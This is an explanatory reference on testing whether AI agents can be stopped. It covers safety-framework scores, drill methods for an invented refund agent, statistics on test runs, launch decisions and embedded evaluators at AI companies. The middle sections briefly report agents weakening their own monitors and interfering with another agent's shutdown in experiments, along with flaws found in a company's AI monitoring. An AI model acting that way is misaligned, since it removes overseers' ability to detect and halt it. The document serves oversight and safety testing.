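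The frameworks' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would have scored 54%, so stronger commitments existed, but no company had adopted them all. The gap between the median and this combined score was largest for governance, at 20% versus 75%. Many governance measures, such as internal audits, are already common in other industries, which may explain why at least some companies could adopt them.

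For a consequence chain, the most important weaknesses are in how the frameworks set thresholds and assign decisions. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. For major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. The study found that measures against loss of control were especially underdeveloped.

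A tester could not write a pass mark from a framework under which a company "may consider" pausing, because the company complies whether or not it pauses.

There were also few checks on the decision-makers. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear explanation, and without change logs, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision was reasonable or the company was backing away from its commitment.

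The low scores are good evidence that the frameworks are vague, but weak evidence about how well the companies would respond to an incident. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that documents may not reflect what companies do in practice. A company could rehearse shutdowns every month without mentioning them in its framework, or promise rehearsals and never hold one. The criteria also come from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, and a company might reasonably prefer a different benchmark.

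A few companies have committed to running drills or exercises. NVIDIA's framework includes safety drills. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, stated that an internal safety advisory group would call for drills on a "recommended minimum yearly basis", because practice could help staff develop good default responses to emergencies, including ways to counter business pressure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 stated, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." It gave more specific scenarios, including pausing training, a security breach involving model weights, and severe jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards).

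OpenAI's sentence only recommends a frequency. Anthropic's gives the purpose of the exercises but not how often they would take place. Neither sets a pass mark or commits the company to publishing the results.

Both companies have since replaced those documents. OpenAI issued a new version in April 2025, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules again after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic comprehensively rewrote its policy in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, after the study, so the study's score for the company describes an older text. A customer or regulator should not rely on either earlier promise unless the current policy repeats it.

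Even a current promise to run drills is not evidence that one took place, so an outsider can't tell a company that practises every quarter from one that has never practised. A company could provide some evidence by publishing the date of a drill, the boundary it tested, how long the stop took, and the number of faults it found and fixed. It may have good reasons to withhold technical details that could help an attacker, but these four facts would reveal little.

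## How much testing is enough: a credible minimum

AI companies' promises rarely specify how much rehearsal is enough, and most AI laws don't either. A company with a launch date still has to decide which tests to run and how often. The decision depends on which faults each method can find and how much passing a test shows about the next real emergency.

### The three methods compared

The table compares the methods as the invented retailer used them. The hours are assumptions and include everyone who takes part.

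| | Documented walkthrough | Tabletop exercise | Staging simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links it exercises | All eight, through documents and small checks | Decide, notify, remedy, authorise restart | Detect, alert, decide, contain, preserve evidence |
| Staff time | 12 hours | 20 hours | 80 hours to build the copy, then 4 hours a run |
| Realism | Low | Fair for judgement, low for software | High for software and answering a page, lower for judgement |
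| Evidence it leaves | Dated permission records, rotas and contracts | Written answers and an after-action report | Measured time to stop and payment records |
| F1: no deputy on the rota | Found | Possible, if someone asks for the name | Only if the first engineer doesn't answer |
| F2: engineer lacks permission | Found | Missed | Would find |
| F3: nobody decides to tell customers | Missed | Found | Missed, unless the run continues to notification |
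| F4: monitor reads a renamed field | Missed | Missed | Found, in the run that started with the agent |
| F5: queued refunds keep paying out | Missed | Missed | Found |
| F6: live sessions stay open | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The table illustrates how the methods differ, but it doesn't show how many faults each would find in a real company. The retailer and its faults are invented, and a different list of faults could have made a different method look best. None of the research cited so far compares all three methods by counting the faults each one finds in the same plan.

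Parts of the pattern would probably hold for any list, though. People in a discussion can't report a software fault that none of them knows about. And if a test service behaves differently from the live one, running the same test again won't reveal the difference.

The table also gives a reason to start with the methods that take less effort. The walkthrough exposed the engineer's missing permission (F2) during office hours. A simulation would have exposed it too, but only after a wasted run at three in the morning.

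### Why eight good links can make an unreliable chain

Suppose each of the eight links works 95% of the time, and a failure in one has no effect on the others. The chance that all eight work is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The retailer would get a complete response to only about two crossings in three, although a reviewer checking any single link would find little wrong. For the whole chain to work 95% of the time, each link would have to work about 99.4% of the time.

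Failures in the first four links (detect, alert, decide and contain) matter more than later ones because those links stop the agent. All four would work in 81% of crossings. That includes the 15% of crossings in which the retailer would stop the agent but fail at a later link, for example by not repaying a customer.

The 95% figure is an assumption, and a real chain may well have several strong links and one weak one. If seven links worked 99% of the time and the eighth only 70%, the chain would work 65% of the time. That is about as bad as before, but the retailer could fix most of the problem by improving the weak link.

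### What a passed run shows

Good and mediocre chains will both usually pass one full run in staging, but a chain that works 66% of the time has only a 29% chance of passing three in a row.

To judge a result, testers can ask how bad the chain could be and still have a reasonable chance of producing it. If the chain works with probability R, it passes n independent runs in a row with probability Rⁿ. When that probability is below 5%, testers can rule out R with 95% confidence. Jose (2023), in *Deriving the Success Run Theorem*, gives the formula for the number of runs they need:

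*n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)*

Here C is the confidence, R is the success rate testers want to show, and ln is the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence in a 95% success rate, the formula gives 58.4, so testers need 59 runs without a failure. For a 90% success rate at the same confidence, they need 29.

| Runs in a row without a failure | Success rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% |
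| 3 | Below 37% |
| 5 | Below 55% |
| 10 | Below 74% |
| 29 | Below 90% |
| 59 | Below 95% |
| 299 | Below 99% |

One passed run therefore excludes only a chain that almost never works.

If one run fails, the total number of runs needed to support the same claim about a 95% success rate rises to 93. In practice, testers would repair the cause and start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different chain. This kind of inference assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as Strigini (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers.

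Strigini was discussing a well-known calculation from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which found that self-driving cars would have to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. The retailer has a much more modest target, but it faces a similar problem with any link it can test only a few times a year.

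A short series of passes can also support very different claims. An early technical report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the example of five tests without a failure. By its formula, testers could claim with 95% confidence that the chain works at least 55% of the time, or with 50% confidence that it works at least 87% of the time. Both claims are correct, so a manager who quotes the 87% should also give the confidence level.

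Readers of a test report also need to know what the testers counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines results at or near zero reported by AI developers. One developer's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, while another's counted tasks that the model could attempt up to 30 times. The paper argues that readers can interpret a count only if they know how the cases were sampled, what behaviour was measured and what counted as an error. If the retailer reported "59 passes out of 59", it could have run the same quiet night 59 times with an empty queue, which would have missed F5 every time.

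Repeated runs matter more when the agent is part of the test, because its behaviour varies between runs. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes that an agent should pass a safety test only if it passes every repeated run. A prohibited action in one run out of five would still be a breach in live use. This rule is good for rejecting agents, but five passes are weak grounds for accepting one, because an agent that takes a prohibited action in one run out of five on average would still pass all five runs 33% of the time.

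### Faults that appear between tests

A chain that passed its test in January may not work in June, because people and software change. Nobody notices a new fault until the agent crosses a boundary.

Engineers who design emergency shutdown equipment have the same problem with valves and sensors. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university lecture slides, explain that this kind of fault can stay hidden until the next test or the next emergency, whichever comes first. For a single component, they give a simple estimate of the share of time it is out of action:

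*average unavailability ≈ fault rate × test interval ÷ 2*

The formula divides by two because a fault can arise at any point between tests, so on average it has existed for about half the interval when testers find it. If the retailer's chain develops one hidden fault every two years, or 0.5 a year, yearly tests would leave the chain broken about 0.5 × 1 ÷ 2 = 25% of the time. Monthly tests would cut that to about 2%.

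The estimate is slightly too high for long intervals, because it counts a second fault even when the first has already broken the chain. The exact calculation takes the probability that at least one fault has occurred by time t, which is 1 − e^(−λt), and averages it over the interval:

*average unavailability = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) ÷ (λτ)*

Here λ is the fault rate and τ is the interval between tests. For yearly tests, λτ is 0.5 and the result is 21%. For monthly tests, the result is still about 2%.

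Both formulas assume that the test finds every fault and that staff repair each one immediately. A tabletop exercise doesn't find faults in software, so holding one every year doesn't shorten the time those faults stay hidden. At the same fault rate, a retailer that relied on tabletop exercises alone would have a 63% chance of at least one hidden software fault after two years.

A long series of passes is not a good reason to stop testing. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component with two hidden failures per million hours. With yearly tests, it would pass for about 56 years on average before failing one. But engineers at a plant with 25 of these components could expect a failed test about every two years.

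### Why links fail together

The 66% figure assumes that links fail independently, but real links often depend on the same person, login service or supplier. If the on-call engineer is ill, for example, there may be nobody to acknowledge the alert, make the decision or save the evidence.

In a simple chain, shared causes increase the chance that everything works, because they concentrate the failures in fewer incidents. With eight links that each work 95% of the time, the chance that all of them work ranges from 60%, if no two links ever fail together, to 95%, if all eight always do. The 66% for independent failures is therefore close to the worst case.

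A backup helps less when it can fail for the same reason as the person or part it backs up. Suppose the engineer and her deputy each miss one page in ten. If they miss pages independently, both will miss the same page 1% of the time. But if half of each person's missed pages come from faults in their shared paging tool, both will miss the same page about 5% of the time. Adding a second deputy on the same tool would hardly help. Lundteigen and Rausand give a similar example of three identical sensors, at least two of which must work. If 10% of failures disable all three at once, these shared failures account for about 87% of the probability that the group fails.

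The agent can also be a shared cause. TechRadar's contributor notes that agents have weakened their own monitors, so the same behaviour could cause a crossing and prevent anyone from detecting it. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* describes an experiment on 17 AI models that tested whether one agent would interfere with another's shutdown. Agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% in control experiments. These results, obtained under controlled conditions, don't show that deployed agents would resist a real shutdown, but they are a reason to test the stop while agents are working together and to keep the controls out of their reach.

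The retailer can look for shared causes by listing every person, account, tool and supplier that each link needs and marking any that appear more than once. Testers can then make one of these unavailable during a staged run, perhaps by switching off the company's chat service before the alert goes out.

### Repeating software tests and human tests

Testers can run the software links many times. If a script takes five minutes to insert artificial refunds, wait for the alert and revoke the credential, 59 runs take just under five hours and can finish overnight. The runs should vary the queue size and traffic volume.

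They can't do the same with people. At one unannounced page a week, 59 pages would take almost 14 months. By then the engineers would have had a lot of practice and some might have left, so the later results would no longer describe the people who answered the first pages.

Large exercises usually get even fewer repetitions. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, participants advise the US president on a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents. RAND ran it four times with different participants. Even if an exercise like this had a clear pass mark and all four groups met it, the results would rule out only success rates below 47%.

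Testing software heavily is still worthwhile, but it can't make up for unreliable human steps. Suppose the retailer raises detection and containment to 99.9% each, while the chances that someone answers the alert and then decides correctly stay at 95% each. The agent would then stop in time in about 90% of crossings, up from 81%. To do much better, the retailer would need a deputy it can reach through a different tool, or an automatic slow-down that starts before anyone answers.

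### A yearly exercise, a demonstrated stop or effort in proportion to harm

For many businesses, the easiest minimum is a yearly tabletop exercise, which already counts as a test of an incident plan under the payment-card standard. The case for stopping there is that the exercise costs little and covers the kind of mistake people made at Cruise and OpenAI.

Experts also seem to consider incident planning cost-effective. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible improvements in AI security based on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists. Incident-response frameworks and playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important priorities. The ranking reflects opinions about developing playbooks and provides no evidence about rehearsing them. As the paper discloses, some of the researchers work for companies that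 sell related services.

A yearly tabletop exercise seems too little for an agent that can pay out money. In the retailer's case, it would reliably find only F3, and software faults would accumulate from year to year.

Others, including Homeland Security Newswire, would give an agent no access until a test has shown that it can be stopped. In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a suitable test for a broadband company. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a supplier, then withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone independently checks that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, any tasks the agent had delegated ended, and the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky would let the company carefully expand the agent's permissions if the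 test succeeds, but would require a repair first if it fails.

This test would probably have found F5, which a yearly discussion would miss. But it mainly checks whether the stop works and is less informative about whether anyone will order it. According to Financial Express, Oren Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents in a paper and found that roughly 80% had no usable stop. In about four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal, not technical. These proportions depend on which incidents became public and how Perez classified them, but they suggest that a company could build a reliable off switch and still lack someone with clear authority to use it.

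A third position is that testing effort should match the possible harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how other fields do this. In aviation, the failures with the worst consequences must be the rarest. In the process industry, which includes chemical plants, companies use "safety integrity levels" that tie the permitted probability of failure to the consequences. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests more test runs where an agent's mistakes would have worse consequences.

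This is sensible, since it would be wasteful to test an agent that only drafts emails as heavily as one that pays out money. But it depends on someone estimating the harm before launch, and the team that wants to launch has a reason to estimate low. Without a fixed minimum, a system rated "low risk" can easily end up not being tested at all.

The disagreement is partly about whether people or software are more likely to fail, and the cases and faults described so far include many failures of both kinds. It is also about how much an organisation can learn from its mistakes after launch. If it can reverse them, a failure in live use may reveal a fault without doing much harm, but this doesn't apply to money that customers have already spent.

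### A proposed minimum

The following minimum is this reference's own judgement. No law, standard or study cited so far sets it. It combines a fixed floor with the principle of proportion, and it applies before an AI agent gets the power to do something that its owner can't undo:

- A walkthrough of the chain, led by someone who did not write the plan.
- One passed end-to-end run in staging for each irreversible boundary, with the person who would really be on call.
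- A tabletop exercise for the links that depend on judgement.
- Written criteria for passing and failing, fixed before the tests begin.

A boundary is irreversible here if the organisation can't fully undo the harm from crossing it. Gulf News makes a similar distinction between software that drafts an email to a supplier and software that is allowed to send it. The retailer's refunds are irreversible because it may never recover the money. It can cancel an unused store voucher, but if customers usually spend vouchers within an hour, it should treat vouchers as irreversible too.

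Whoever leads the walkthrough needs some independence but also access to the records. Kim and colleagues note that outside auditors may lack access to important information, while internal ones may have conflicts of interest. For a refund agent, a colleague from another department, as in the retailer's walkthrough, is a reasonable compromise. The US agencies had more dangerous systems in mind, and their October 2026 practices recommend independent external auditors, according to The Vanguard USA.

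The main purpose of requiring one passed run is to find faults, since a single pass shows little about reliability. If a fault breaks the chain with probability q in each run, the chance of finding it in n runs is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. One run is certain to reveal a fault that breaks the chain every time. A fault that breaks it half the time has a 50% chance of appearing in one run and an 88% chance of appearing in three. Missing permissions and renamed fields usually cause a failure every time a test reaches them, so the first complete run is likely to be the most valuable.

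However, the run has to be complete, starting with the agent's own actions and continuing until well after the last payment, with a queue at least as long as on the busiest day. The retailer would need three runs to get one pass, because F4 would make the first fail and F5 the second.

The on-call engineer has to take part in the staged run because a tester who knows the plan would probably respond faster and might have wider permissions. The tabletop exercise can then focus on decisions that the staged run doesn't test well, such as whether to tell customers and who may approve a restart.

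Each link in the chain should have its own criteria. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* calls for minimum acceptable results to be set before the runs begin, and reports each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. Another useful criterion, from Eurasia Review, is that staff can continue essential work without the AI system. For example, the retailer could require customer service to process 50 refunds by hand in an afternoon.

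### The objection from cost

Under the assumptions in the comparison table, the retailer would spend 12 hours on the walkthrough, 20 on the tabletop exercise and 92 on building the staging copy and running three simulations. At $75 an hour, these 124 hours would cost $9,300. The faulty update in the earlier example would cause the retailer to pay out that much in a little over five minutes.

Delaying the launch may cost more than the testing itself. If the agent would save the retailer $5,000 a week and testing postpones the launch by two weeks, the total cost rises to $19,300. That is still less than the cost of 11 minutes of faulty refunds, but it could be too much for an agent that saves only a few hundred dollars a month. In that case, the retailer could give the agent less authority, for example by having it prepare refunds for a person to approve.

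A company with 20 irreversible boundaries could test them all on one staging copy, but one four-hour run for each would take 80 hours. Some boundaries may share a monitor and stop command, but each still needs its own run because its trigger could fail in a different way.

Demanding statistical proof is much harder to justify when testing people. Waking engineers 59 times to show that they answer at least 95% of pages would be expensive and unpleasant, and the result would soon be out of date.

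### The objection from false assurance

A single passed test doesn't justify telling customers that the company has "fully tested" its emergency stop. It also doesn't justify managers raising the agent's limits or watching it less closely, which could make the retailer less safe.

As with the walkthrough, the retailer can reduce the danger by reporting only what happened: on one night with 400 refunds in the queue, one engineer stopped the agent within 18 minutes. The person who leads the walkthrough should also choose the date and queue size, so that the team can't pick an easy case.

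Part of this objection remains valid, although an untested plan can give false assurance too. No study cited so far shows that organisations meeting a minimum like this one handle real incidents better. The case for the minimum rests on the faults the tests can expose, so a company that found none would have learned fairly little from its 124 hours. It would at least have a measured time to stop instead of a calculated one.

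The minimum is too low for some systems. Under the process industry's standard, even the lowest of the four safety integrity levels requires a rarely used safety function to fail in fewer than one in ten emergencies. Showing a 90% success rate takes 29 runs without a failure, so one pass is far too few. An organisation whose agent could injure people should automate as much of the stop as possible and test it hundreds of times.

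### The objection from small organisations

A shop with three employees probably buys its refund agent from a supplier. The shop has no engineers and can't build a staging copy, so the full minimum might seem to rule out using an agent.

The requirement depends on what the agent can do, not on the size of the company. If the agent only prepares refunds and the owner approves each one, the agent can't make an irreversible payment by itself, and the shop doesn't need a staged run. This works only if the owner reads each refund before approving it, which becomes unrealistic at 80 an hour. Limiting an agent's authority has some expert support, since the leaders surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better permission frameworks third in importance.

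The low enforced cap suggested earlier for a small shop would also be enough. With a $200 daily cap, an agent that went wrong on Friday evening could pay out at most $600 by the end of Sunday. The owner could check the cap by requesting $201 through the provider's test account. The tabletop exercise might be a half-hour conversation with one employee about who contacts customers when the owner is on a plane.

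A shop that wants the agent to make larger payments without approval should ask the supplier for a test account and do one run with the alert going to the owner's own phone. If the supplier can't provide a test account, the shop can reasonably keep the agent on drafts or a low cap, even though a competitor might take the risk.

### What the minimum would still miss

The minimum could easily miss intermittent faults. If a fault breaks the chain in one run out of 20, a single run has a 95% chance of missing it. The minimum would also miss situations that nobody thought to test. Cruise, for example, could have passed a staged run with an ordinary collision without learning how its car would respond if it misclassified an impact and a person was under the car.

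The retailer's open sessions (F6) would also remain. The walkthrough, the tabletop exercise and the staged runs would all pass, and another 59 clean runs in staging would not help.

The $1 live test described earlier would find F6, and the retailer should do it if its payment provider agrees. The test isn't part of the general minimum because some actions have no harmless live version. For example, an organisation can't safely let its agent send a false tip to the police to test whether it would stop sending them. In such cases, the organisation has to rely on the supplier's description of the live service and treat that description as unverified.

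## Acting on the results: launch, repair, retest and outside checks

The invented retailer has found and corrected five faults, but it still hasn't tested one assumption, that the live payment provider ends open sessions when an engineer revokes a credential. It can launch the refund agent, launch it with tighter limits, or hold it back until the chain passes another test. AI developers go through a similar cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before they decide on a release, according to a standards specialist in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

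### The evidence file

The person who makes the launch decision probably did not observe the test, so they need records they can check. The evidence file contains the specification as it stood on the day of the test, the configuration tested, timestamps, the observers' names, any deviations from the test plan, and each fault with its owner and deadline.

It should also list what nobody tested. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, an opinion article by a vice president at the security vendor AttackIQ, recommends stating what an exercise left out of scope. The article also warns that one team may count an alert as a success while another expects containment, so every entry should define "passed".

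This is the retailer's completed entry for F5, the queue that kept paying out.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Specification | Last refund no more than 18 minutes after refunds pass $5,000 in any 60 minutes |
| Configuration | Version numbers of the model, prompt, refund policy, monitor, alert rule and stop command; provider's test service; 400 refunds of $60 in the queue |
| Observers | Controller from the website team; accountant from another department |
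| Timestamps, Tuesday, October 20 | Crossing 3:00 a.m.; page 3:01; acknowledged 3:05; decision 3:11; credential revoked 3:12; last refund 3:25:20 |
| Result | Fail, by 7 minutes 20 seconds |
| Deviation (added October 22) | Artificial records used an old field name, so this run did not test detection properly |
| Fault | Revoking the credential does not stop queued refunds; $24,000 paid after the stop |
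| Repair | Stop command also freezes the queue. Owner: payments engineer. Deadline: October 23 |
| Retest, October 27 | Same queue; no refunds after the stop command; pass |
| Remaining work | Name the staff who will check frozen refunds. Owner: customer service manager. Deadline: October 30 |
| Not tested | Whether the live provider ends open sessions |

The testers added the deviation two days later, after the second run exposed F4. They dated the addition and left the original entry alone, so a reader can see what they knew at the time. The timestamps should come from the payment service and the paging tool, not from someone's notes. National Law Review reports that, for real incidents, the US agencies want logs that are time-stamped and hard to tamper with. Test records should be kept with the same care.

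### Which faults should block the launch

The retailer should decide what blocks a launch before it sees the results, just as it does with the pass mark. A workable rule is to block the launch for any fault that could stop the organisation from noticing a crossing, halting the system in time, or telling and repaying the people affected. All five faults the retailer found meet this test. Correcting F3, the confusion over who tells customers, took one new line in the specification, so there was no good reason to launch with it, even if it looks minor beside a broken monitor.

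Some faults can wait until after launch. For example, if the paging tool records times in the wrong time zone, an investigator will lose a few minutes converting them. The retailer can accept such a fault if it knows the most it could lose, has a temporary safeguard, and gives the repair an owner and a deadline.

The open sessions are a harder case, because the retailer doesn't know whether the fault exists. A 30-minute open session could cost $54,000, far above the $20,000 loss the retailer said it could bear, so it shouldn't launch the agent without a cap. But if the payment system enforces a cap of $6,000 an hour, the agent can pay out at most $1,000 beyond the threshold in any hour, even through an open session. The retailer could reasonably launch with that cap and test the sessions within a week. Until then, customer service would have to pay any genuine refunds beyond the cap by hand.

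The person who signs for the remaining risk should be accountable for any loss and have the power to delay the launch. At the retailer, this is the finance director, provided his bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. He signs for a stated amount until a stated date. If the date passes without a repair or a new decision, the low cap stays. He can accept a loss of the retailer's own money, but he should not accept a fault that would leave customers unpaid for weeks, because they would bear the harm without having been consulted.

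### Faults that stay on the list

Faults recorded during testing may still be unrepaired at launch. The findings cited so far from studies of emergency exercises don't include the share of recorded corrections that organisations later completed, so there is no reliable completion rate to apply to an AI system. Even a high rate can leave repairs unfinished. If each of six repairs has an independent 90% chance of being finished by launch day, the chance that all six are finished is about 53%.

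A finished repair can also be too narrow, as Knight Capital's was in 2011 and OpenAI's was in July 2026. Outsiders often can't tell whether a repair worked. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring. The researchers found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, which may well be true, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

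FedScoop points out that closing a repair ticket proves only that someone completed an action. To find out whether the defence improved, the team has to repeat the test that failed. This applies to procedures as well as software. The retailer's new wording for F3 needs another exercise, preferably with a different story, in which the head of operations and the lawyer again write down who decides.

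Kim and colleagues note that AI audits rarely succeed in holding organisations accountable, and that an audit should come with concrete plans for what follows it, such as disclosure. As a simple penalty, the retailer could halve the agent's hourly cap whenever a repair misses its deadline. This would give the team that wants the agent to do more a reason to finish the repair.

### When an old result no longer counts

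OpenAI explains in guidance on third-party evaluations that a modern model's performance depends partly on its environment and surrounding setup. The response depends on these and other factors, including the people on the rota. The table shows which changes should lead the retailer to treat an old pass as void, and what it should repeat.

| Change | What could go wrong | Test to repeat |
|---|---|---|
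| New model version | The agent retries or batches refunds differently | Staged run that starts with the agent |
| New tool or permission | The stop command doesn't reach it | List of credentials; full staged run |
| Changed alert rule or data format | The monitor calculates the wrong total, as in F4 | Detection test with records from the current software |
| Staff turnover | The new engineer lacks permission or practice | Permission check; unannounced page |
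| New supplier | The supplier handles revoked credentials differently | Full staged run; live drill |
| Busier season than the test assumed | The queue is too long for staff to check | Staged run with a longer queue |

The retailer won't always know about a change. A model supplier might update a model without changing its name, or a payment provider might lengthen its sessions, so their contracts should require notice. The retailer can also run a short program each morning that compares the versions in the evidence file with those in use and lowers the cap if they differ.

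Retesting everything after every edit would be wasteful. If the retailer changed its prompt every week and held a four-hour staged run each time, those runs alone would take 208 hours a year. For small wording changes, an automated overnight test is probably enough, as long as someone outside the launch team decides what counts as small.

### A live drill for open sessions

The retailer can look for F6 after launch by extending the $1 live test described earlier to also measure how long a session stays open. The test should be small enough that the worst result does no lasting harm.

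The retailer asks its provider for a spare credential with the same session settings as the agent's. The credential can send only $1 at a time, only to an account the retailer owns, and no more than $100 in total. On a quiet Monday morning in the first week, with the provider's agreement, the testers take these steps:

1. A tester opens a session with the spare credential and sends $1 to confirm that it works.
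2. The on-call engineer revokes the credential with the command she would use for the agent's.
3. The tester sends another $1 through the open session every minute, until the provider refuses a payment or an hour has passed.
4. The retailer moves the money back and adds the provider's log to the evidence file.

Suppose the payments go through for 30 minutes. The retailer has found F6 for a few transaction fees, without real customers noticing. It can ask the provider to end each session as soon as someone revokes its credential. If the provider can't do this, limiting sessions to two minutes would reduce the possible loss from $54,000 to $3,600. After repeating the drill successfully, the retailer could raise the agent's cap to the planned $20,000 an hour.

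If the provider refuses the first payment after the engineer revokes the credential, the assumption was correct, at least for that credential and that version of the service. The drill doesn't test a busy agent with many sessions open at once, so the retailer still relies on the cap in that case.

### Who should run the test

The team that built the refund agent usually knows most about testing it and has the strongest reason to want a pass. This can affect the result even if the team is honest. For example, they might choose a short queue because it is quicker to set up.

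A second team inside the company is the cheapest remedy. It knows the systems and can get the records, but it works for the same chief executive, who may want the launch. It needs the authority to declare the test failed and a manager who isn't judged on launch dates. An outside auditor has less to lose from reporting bad news, but depends on the client for access and often for payment. NPR says outside AI evaluators work under a lopsided balance of power and without uniform rules.

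Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months. The main argument for them, made in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model, including how it responds to concerning behaviour, and outsiders who test only a finished model can't see those procedures. Apollo Research does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports the argument. Testing a finished model would not have shown how on-call staff handled the alert of June 27.

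The refund agent needs a simpler check. For a medium-sized retailer, an accountant from another department and an outside reviewer once a year would be enough. They would not be enough for the developers of the most capable models, because much of those developers' safety testing remains in-house, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

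### What happened to the pledges of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to accept them, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator six days later. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what would make such evaluators independent, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They wrote that, at a minimum, AI developers should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's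 Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic also pays for the work directly, although it thinks pooled or government money should eventually replace this. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic accepts that no standards yet exist for evaluators' access or reporting, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

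On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Three weeks later, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

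OpenAI followed on November 16, when its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The table shows what both companies have arranged. "Alignment" here means whether models behave as their developers intend.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | Test models and their safeguards | Paid by Anthropic |
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, including faster AI research | Six staff; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
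| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Check whether models covertly resist control, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; OpenAI approves the employees they speak to |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; unpaid; no published results on internal-only models |
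| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

So far, OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised. The best evidence comes from one of its own assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the research teams. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

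OpenAI says that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce does plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes a fair middle position, welcoming the choice of assessors but concluding that the terms fall short of the pledge.

None of these tasks tests a whole consequence chain, from the alert to the restart. The closest is a second METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but the two have only a preliminary agreement on it, and it mainly concerns detection. A company can have on-site evaluators and still not know whether its on-call staff would stop a misbehaving agent at night.

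### Publishing the results

Publishing a test result lets customers and other companies judge the claim that a system can be stopped, and makes it awkward to leave a fault unrepaired. It can also help an attacker. If the retailer announced that its payment sessions stay open for 30 minutes, a fraudster would know how long he had, so the retailer should repair the fault before publishing the details. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This is reasonable if the delay has an end date, since otherwise a company could hold back a report by never finishing the repair.

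Confidentiality is a harder problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. They know this because METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. In the earlier pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a summary.

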